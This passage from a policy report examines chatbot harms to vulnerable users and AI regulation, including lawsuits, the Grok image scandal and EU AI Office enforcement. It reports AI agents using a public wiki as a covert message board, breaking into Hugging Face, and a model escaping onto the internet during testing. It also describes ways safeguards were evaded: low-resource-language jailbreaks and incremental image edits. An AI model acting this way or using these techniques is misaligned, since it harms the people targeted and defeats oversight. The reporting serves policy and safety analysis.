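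Safeguards also work less well in some languages than in others. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and got past GPT-4's safeguards with 79% of them. The same requests in English succeeded less than 1% of the time. The experiment tested deliberate attacks, but a safeguard that misses a dangerous request in Zulu may also miss a cry for help. In 2025 Yong and other colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety and found that the field still concentrated on English, although most ChatGPT users mainly use other languages.

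Chatbots often have difficulty with less obvious messages from people in mental distress. Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND (2025) put 30 questions related to suicide to three chatbots, 100 times each, after 13 clinicians had rated how risky each question would be to answer. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest questions and never directly answered the most dangerous ones. All three chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots replied appropriately to symptoms such as delusions and suicidal thoughts less than 80% of the time, compared with 93% for human therapists. Neither study followed real patients, so neither shows how many people were harmed by bad replies. The comparison with therapists also makes the alternative to chatbots look better than it is, because many people who confide in a chatbot have no therapist.

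These gaps have different causes, so fixing one may leave the others. Translating the safety training would help the Zulu speaker but would not reduce a model's bias against people who speak Bavarian.

### Children and companion chatbots

Children are vulnerable in more than one of these ways. They have less experience of manipulation, they can't easily complain, and their habits are still forming. Many also use AI companions. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American charity, 72% of teenagers had tried one and about half used one regularly.

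The first prominent lawsuit came in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI. The company denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. Even if that is true, the figure is troubling, because a person who had to give the same advice that often would presumably have alerted someone.

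Kentucky sued Character.AI on 8 January, the first suit by a state over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had asked more than a dozen companies for stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional replies. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Complaint*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported the same month that several states had subpoenaed OpenAI. New York and California lead that investigation, which covers children, older people and other vulnerable users, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*.

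On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state courts. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate so that people would trust it and use it longer, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. Some also want limits on self-improving models, a demand that has little to do with protecting teenagers.

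OpenAI responded to the eight states' lawsuits by saying that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. It had launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stricter safeguards, in August (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). None of the eight cases has reached a judgment.

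The states rely on consumer protection law, so they mainly have to show that OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was. That is easier than proving that a conversation caused a death, which a bereaved family suing over a defective product usually has to do. The states could also win even if no one establishes how many teenagers the chatbot harmed or helped.

Character.AI went further than warnings in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. People harmed by a violation of the law can sue. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Three hours is a long time for a 12-year-old,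 and the reminders probably do least for children who are already dependent on a chatbot.

On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred children from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably cause certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom feared that this would amount to banning minors from using conversational AI. SB 243 guarantees every child a few protections and accepts the remaining harm, while AB 1064 would have accepted almost no risk of the listed harms, even if other children lost the benefits of chatbots.

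In the EU, companion chatbots are not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so their providers have mainly transparency duties. But Article 5(1)(b) forbids providers to exploit a child's age in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Suppose a companion chatbot begs a 13-year-old not to log off, and she stays up until two every night for a year and starts failing at school. One message would hardly count as significant harm, but the year of lost sleep and failing grades might, because the Act's preamble includes harms that accumulate over time. An authority would need records of many conversations to prove this, which is a good reason to require providers to measure how often their chatbots try to stop users from leaving.

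### Sexualised images made with Grok

A product can harm people who do not use it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. A woman could become a victim if she or anyone else had posted a holiday picture of her.

Estimates of the scale differ in what they count. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 were sexualised and that 101 of those probably showed children,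 which implies totals of about three million and 23,000. Because the estimate for children rests on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and the software that judged people's ages may have added further errors.

Not all of the three million images are cases of abuse, since some people sexualised pictures of themselves. CCDH did not look at the prompts or original photographs or try to determine consent, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out. But the harm clearly falls mostly on women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

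X limited image generation to paying users in January and then added technical blocks. According to TechSpot, it also told the press that people who prompted Grok for illegal content would face the same consequences as those who uploaded it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined two million public conversations with Grok from the following two months, February and March, and found about 50,000 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as suspicious, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526, or about 3% of the conversations with images, someone had asked for an intimate image and Grok had complied. In all but 57 of those, the user referred to the person pictured as someone else, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the person had not consented.

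The 3% can't be compared directly with CCDH's 65%, because CCDH counted every sexualised picture, while the study that found 3% counted fulfilled requests for intimate images. Its researchers also could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed for being abusive. About 81% of the targets appeared to be women. The study classes 23% as private individuals, but its model identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time, so that figure is very unreliable.

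A per-user error rate would miss harm to people who appear in the images but didn't ask for them. If a man asks Grok to undress a colleague and gets the picture he wanted, a satisfaction survey would count that as a success. The provider also has to count the harm to the people in the pictures. It shouldn't average that harm across all images, because 97 harmless images don't reduce the harm to a woman shown in one of the other three.

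Two of the study's findings are useful for prevention. First, users often reached an intimate image through several small edits, such as a shorter hem and then a sheerer fabric, so a filter that checks each request separately can miss the result. Second, nine of the 839 users responsible made about a fifth of the requests, so suspending their accounts could have stopped some 310 images.

*Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) described a worldwide backlash by 6 January. France, the UK, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil quickly opened inquiries, and later that month the European Commission began a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. CDT and others had foreseen the danger and named such images in their letter about the draft Code of Practice.

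X had its own duty to assess these risks. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that none of the company's three annual risk assessments covered Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only had to enforce its existing law. For Grok on X, enforcement might well have been enough. But the heaviest duties of the Digital Services Act apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and most websites built only to undress people in photographs are far smaller.

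The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers general image tools that lack adequate safeguards as well as systems built for abuse. The European Parliament and Council list examples of such safeguards, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. Providers must respond when people find a way round them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and victims can complain whether or not they have an account, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

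When the person shown is an adult, the ban applies only if the image shows intimate parts, such as exposed breasts or buttocks, or sexually explicit activity. It does not cover a realistic picture of a colleague in a bikini, though that was among the most common requests in January. Of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, 42% involved removing clothes or showing more of the body, and many of those would not have exposed enough to fall under the ban. Legislators chose this limit because a wider ban could cover virtual fitting rooms and a good deal of satire. With this limit, many of the women who complained in January would get no help from the law today, although they may have claims under national laws on privacy or the use of their image.

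The ban also does not cover private individuals who make such images at home, because they are not deployers. National criminal law has to cover them instead. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing these images where doing so is likely to cause the victim serious harm.

### What protection costs

To protect children separately, a provider has to find out which users are children. Suppose a chatbot has 36 million adult users and 4 million minors, and software estimates their ages from how they write. If it misses 10% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, 400,000 children get the adult version and 1.8 million adults get the children's version. Those adults can usually correct the mistake by showing an identity document, but stored documents can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs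 of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor held to review appeals about age.

A better method is the prototype app that the Commission published in 2025, which lets people prove they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. This removes most of the privacy objection, but people still need a document to set up the app. Homeless people and undocumented migrants often have none, so a strict age check can protect children while excluding other vulnerable people. A provider could avoid much of this problem by making the default version safe enough for a 15-year-old and asking for proof of age only for the few features that are not, such as erotic role play.

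Refusals can also harm vulnerable people. In a survey that McBain and colleagues published in 2025, 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those said it had helped. Feeling helped is weak evidence of being better off, as the sycophantic update to GPT-4o showed. Still, a gay teenager with hostile parents may have nobody else to ask. If the chatbot ends the conversation as soon as he mentions self-harm, the provider records less risk, but he faces the same danger alone. A reply that continues the conversation, asks whether he is in danger now and offers a crisis line is harder to build and test, but it is the better safeguard.

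Parental alerts raise the same problem. A message to a parent after a conversation about suicide could be lifesaving for most children but dangerous for a child whose father is the reason for the conversation. The average rule favours alerting every parent. A minimum guarantee would add another option, such as having a trained person decide whom to call.

### When participation changes something

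Providers and officials tend to overlook these exceptions because few of them have been in such situations. People who have can say what a safeguard will do in practice. Survivors of image-based abuse, for example, have told researchers that platforms' reporting systems are opaque and hostile. In an earlier audit of X, which Fontana and colleagues cite, reports of non-consensual nudity led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints got images taken down quickly. A company that checked only whether it had a reporting system would have wrongly concluded that victims had a remedy.

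Participation can also change who controls the product. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, gathered more than 300 hours of recorded speech from its community and built its own speech recognition for the Māori language. It still controls who may use the recordings. Speakers of languages that large developers neglect seldom have that much say over how well a model serves them.

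More often, consultation comes too late or carries no power. Civil society groups took part throughout the drafting of the Code of Practice, but the drafters still moved the risks they cared about to an optional appendix. In their letter, the groups suspected that the drafters were under pressure to keep the Code short so that more companies would sign. If so, the companies had more bargaining power than the groups, because a voluntary code is worthless if providers refuse to sign it but can go ahead without a charity's support. The final text did restore part of what the groups had asked for, so their objections had some effect.

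Whether participation was more than a formality depends on whether people were asked while the design could still change, whether they were paid for their time, and whether anyone had to answer them in writing. It also helps to ask the provider for one decision that it reversed as a result. If a company consulted 50 teenagers about its companion chatbot and changed only the colour of the break reminder, their participation had little effect on the design.

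People consulted about harms to vulnerable groups may disagree. Parents' groups often want more monitoring than teenagers do, and a charity for older people may speak for members who are healthier and better connected than the older people most at risk from a chatbot. Consultation therefore can't replace measuring the harm. For example, teenagers can tell a provider that classmates get round the age check by borrowing an older brother's account, but the provider still has to find out how many do.

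## What have governments enacted, and what has enforcement shown?

A legal duty to measure harm achieves little if nobody can check the measurements. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could only ask whether they were complying. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand evidence and fine companies that withhold it. Other governments regulate many of the same companies differently, and most of their laws are just as new.

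### What the AI Office can do

The Commission supervises model providers through its AI Office. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the powers article by article. The Office can request documents and information, and test a model or have others test it. The Commission can then order a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, or withdraw or recall it. Before such an order, the two sides normally hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission may make binding.

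Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €20 million in sales could in theory be fined three-quarters of its annual revenue, although fines must be proportionate. The Commission can also fine companies for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

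National authorities supervise most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, gave the AI Office more of this work. Under the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the Office alone supervises systems that come from the same corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on, and those within a very large platform or search engine. National authorities keep some sensitive areas, including policing, border management, the courts and finance, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release.

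Officials may use information from a Digital Services Act case to enforce the AI Act only if the company agrees, which could slow the Office down. ChatGPT now falls under both laws, so OpenAI could refuse and make the Commission request the same evidence twice.

### From questions to investigations

The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent providers a letter titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their heavier duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

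Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the safety questions from the EU's AI Office covered how companies prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked about copyright at more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. A year after the summary became mandatory, many developers had published only basic information or none.

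The Commission did not send a request to every provider. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that officials were already in close dialogue with some. Dialogue saves work, but it gives the Commission less leverage, because its power to fine companies for misleading answers applies to formal requests. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company if it ignores that too.

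The Commission's tone hardened in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and it filed an incident report. The Commission would not disclose when the report arrived. Cornelißen points out that the timing matters because the Act requires reports without undue delay, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

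By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's cyberattacks (dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026)). These included the Hugging Face intrusion and attacks on three organisations by an Anthropic model that had reached the internet during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. Officials also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

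In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months is a short time to build a case, especially one that depends on how far the Act's research exemption reaches. If the Commission rushed a fine and the Court of Justice annulled it, other providers would have less reason to fear later fines.

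### Staff and self-declarations

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its safety team. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more, if the EU's 2027 budget allows. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all the new staff joined the compliance and safety teams, those teams would have only 110 people.

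The AI Office has also had trouble filling senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had attracted some excellent researchers but had not yet found a head for its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed the adviser. Virkkunen assured Parliament that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, as quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps, and by September it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

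By a rough calculation, the 38 people in the safety team could check about 26 models a year if they did nothing else, which would barely cover the models that were already above the compute threshold in 2025. This assumes that each person works 220 days a year and that checking a provider's work on one risk takes four testers 20 working days, or 80 person-days. Checking the four risks that the Code of Practice makes compulsory would then take 320 person-days per model.

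The Office therefore has to rely largely on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter in November, Pour Demain, two other organisations, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament asked EU leaders to change this. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about compute and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where necessary. Before the powers took effect, another group told the Commission in a letter that the regime's credibility depended on the use of penalties. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that letter, wanted the Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models.

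A Commission official told Soares that the Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. By October, Virkkunen was promising "all necessary steps" to make companies comply. The Commission also has to consider how the US government will react. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law.

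The Office could check companies' claims by re-running a random sample of the evaluations they report. If it re-ran a tenth of them, a company that had misreported five results would have a 41% chance of being caught. Insiders can also reveal what tests miss, and the Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on models. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asks the Commission to better protect people who provide information in its planned procedures for AI systems. Stronger protection seems worthwhile because an engineer who fears exposure is unlikely to report a falsified test.

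### The delayed high-risk rules

The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, were due to apply. It postponed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* stresses that the Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

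In the law's preamble, the European Union says it delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission had heard similar complaints in its consultations. Without a standard, the firm selling the recruitment assistant would have to guess how much bias testing is enough, and might have to repeat the work once the standard appeared. An applicant would also gain little from a rule that no authority in her country was ready to enforce.

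The Commission wanted the rules to start only after it had confirmed that standards and other tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They were right to reject it, because companies help write the standards and would have had a reason to delay them.

Opponents thought the EU should not have reopened the Act. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that reopening it creates legal uncertainty and undermines the work of businesses that had already prepared. AlgorithmWatch warns in *The AI Omnibus* that the new ban on sexualised images should not distract people from the delayed safeguards. EDRi objects in *AI Omnibus deal* that providers will put less information in the public database, making it harder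 for outsiders to check whether a company has wrongly exempted its product from the high-risk rules. Parliament nevertheless approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*).

If a biased recruitment assistant wrongly rejects 200 women a year, a 16-month delay means about 270 more wrongful rejections. The delay will last longer for some products. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A firm could launch its assistant in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. Products built on language models seldom stay unchanged for long, but the preamble does not specify whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. The Commission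 should settle that before the deadline, because the answer will determine how many products the rules cover at first.

### How other countries regulate

The table compares the EU's rules for models with five other regimes.

| Regime | What triggers duties | Which harms count | What companies must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | A general-purpose model; heavier duties presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Document the model; for systemic risk, also test it, reduce risks and report incidents | AI Office |
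| California, SB 53 | A model above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Attorney general; the emergency services office receives reports |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general |
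| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Generative AI, listed "high-impact" uses, and some models above 10^26 FLOP | Harm to life, safety and basic rights | Label AI output, manage risks, arrange human oversight | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| China, generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public | Banned political content, discrimination, violations of other people's rights | Pass a security assessment and register, if the service could influence public opinion | Cyberspace Administration |
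| UK | No general AI trigger | Whatever each regulator already covers | Obey existing law; testing of advanced models is voluntary | Existing regulators; AI Security Institute |

The American and Korean compute thresholds are ten times the EU's. The training compute of the 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier example falls between them, so the model is presumed to pose systemic risk under EU law but is not covered by California's. To be covered in South Korea, a model must also use the most advanced technology and have a broad impact. When the Korean law took effect in January 2026, officials said that no model yet met all the criteria. China's approval requirement depends on whether a model is offered to the public, regardless of its size, so a small public chatbot may need approval while a much more powerful model that a company uses only internally does not.

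Which harms a law covers matters even more than its threshold. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. The intrusion at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would not clearly qualify on that ground, although the EU's Code covers serious cybersecurity breaches. SB 53 also would not count a chatbot's harm to thousands of suicidal users as catastrophic, because each case is a separate event. South Korea's list of high-impact uses includes recruitment and lending, so its law already covers the recruitment assistant, almost two years before the EU's rules apply to it.

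California lets each large developer write its own safety framework but makes that framework legally binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. A court would have to decide what a company meant by its own rule, and companies may respond by writing vaguer rules.

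China specifies much more. Under technical requirements published in 2024, testers put at least 1,000 questions to a model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Other regulators could usefully copy the limit on unnecessary refusals, even if they reject China's list of forbidden questions, which includes criticism of the political system.

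China's regulator checks these results before a public release, while the EU and California act mostly afterwards. In the UK, the AI Security Institute tests advanced models with the developers' consent but has no power to block them. Existing regulators can act where their powers apply. In January 2026, the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X over Grok under the country's online safety law. But no regulator is clearly responsible for a general-purpose model until someone puts it to a regulated use. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but the country still relies mainly on existing regulators.

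Maximum penalties vary widely. South Korea's largest fine is 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose any fines. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its revenue, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

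### Overriding state law in the US

The US Congress has not passed a general law on advanced AI, so the main American rules come from the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years. That December, President Trump issued an executive order in which he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for federal legislation to override many of them. The order cannot by itself repeal a state law.

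Supporters of a single federal law argue that companies should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. This concern is reasonable for laws on hiring or chatbots, which vary a lot between states, but weak for laws on the largest models, because New York deliberately brought its law close to California's. Opponents fear that Congress would override the state laws and put little in their place. Congress could avoid this by setting minimum duties that states may exceed, but companies would still face different rules.

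After the Hugging Face incident, some members of Congress proposed requiring a "kill switch" that would let developers suspend a dangerous model. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. They take control in January 2027, but a bill will still need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber. US policy can also affect access to models abroad. Cornelißen points out that US restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed how quickly European customers can lose a model.

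### What compliance costs

The available cost figures for the EU's high-risk rules are forecasts. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value. The study behind the proposal also estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. That is a larger burden for a four-person firm with one product than for a large manufacturer, which usually has such a system already and can spread the cost over many products.

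The Omnibus is meant to reduce this disadvantage. Eunews (2025) reports an estimated saving of at least €225 million a year from lighter documentation for small and medium-sized firms and slightly larger ones. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a larger figure, up to €5 billion by 2029, but it covers a whole package of digital reforms. Neither figure subtracts the cost of any harm that the omitted paperwork would have prevented. If the maker of the recruitment assistant saves €10,000 on documentation and an employer misses a bias as a result, costing applicants €50,000, the net loss to society is €40,000.

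### Better paperwork or less harm?

Companies have changed their documents and procedures. Large developers have published safety frameworks in California. More than 180 organisations have signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security, and 346 generative AI services had registered in China by March 2025. OpenAI now sends incident reports to Brussels and has created an internal procedure to send them faster. The laws did not cause all of these changes, because several developers had safety frameworks before any law required them.

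Evidence that harm has fallen is much harder to find. The EU's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so enforcing them cannot have made hiring fairer. The duties on the most advanced models did apply when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. The duties therefore did not prevent every serious incident, but nobody knows how many there would have been without them, and counting incident reports won't settle whether they reduced harm.

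New York City's law on hiring software shows how audit and disclosure requirements can fall short. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audits. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide whether their software is covered. In 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The law also sets no maximum level of bias, so an employer can publish an audit showing severe bias and keep using the software.

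Regulation can change what models do, at least when a regulator tests their answers. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) found that Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics far more often than American models did. The comparison can't isolate the effect of China's 2023 rules, because Chinese censorship long predates them and also shapes the text that models learn from. A regulator can also succeed at changing models in a way that makes people worse off.

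The EU's delay gives researchers a chance to collect better evidence. They could send matched pairs of CVs through recruitment products now, repeat the test after December 2027, and compare products sold in the EU with similar ones sold only elsewhere. If bias fell faster in the products sold in the EU, the rules would be a plausible reason. The first test has to happen before companies start preparing for the deadline, so someone would need to fund it in 2027 at the latest.
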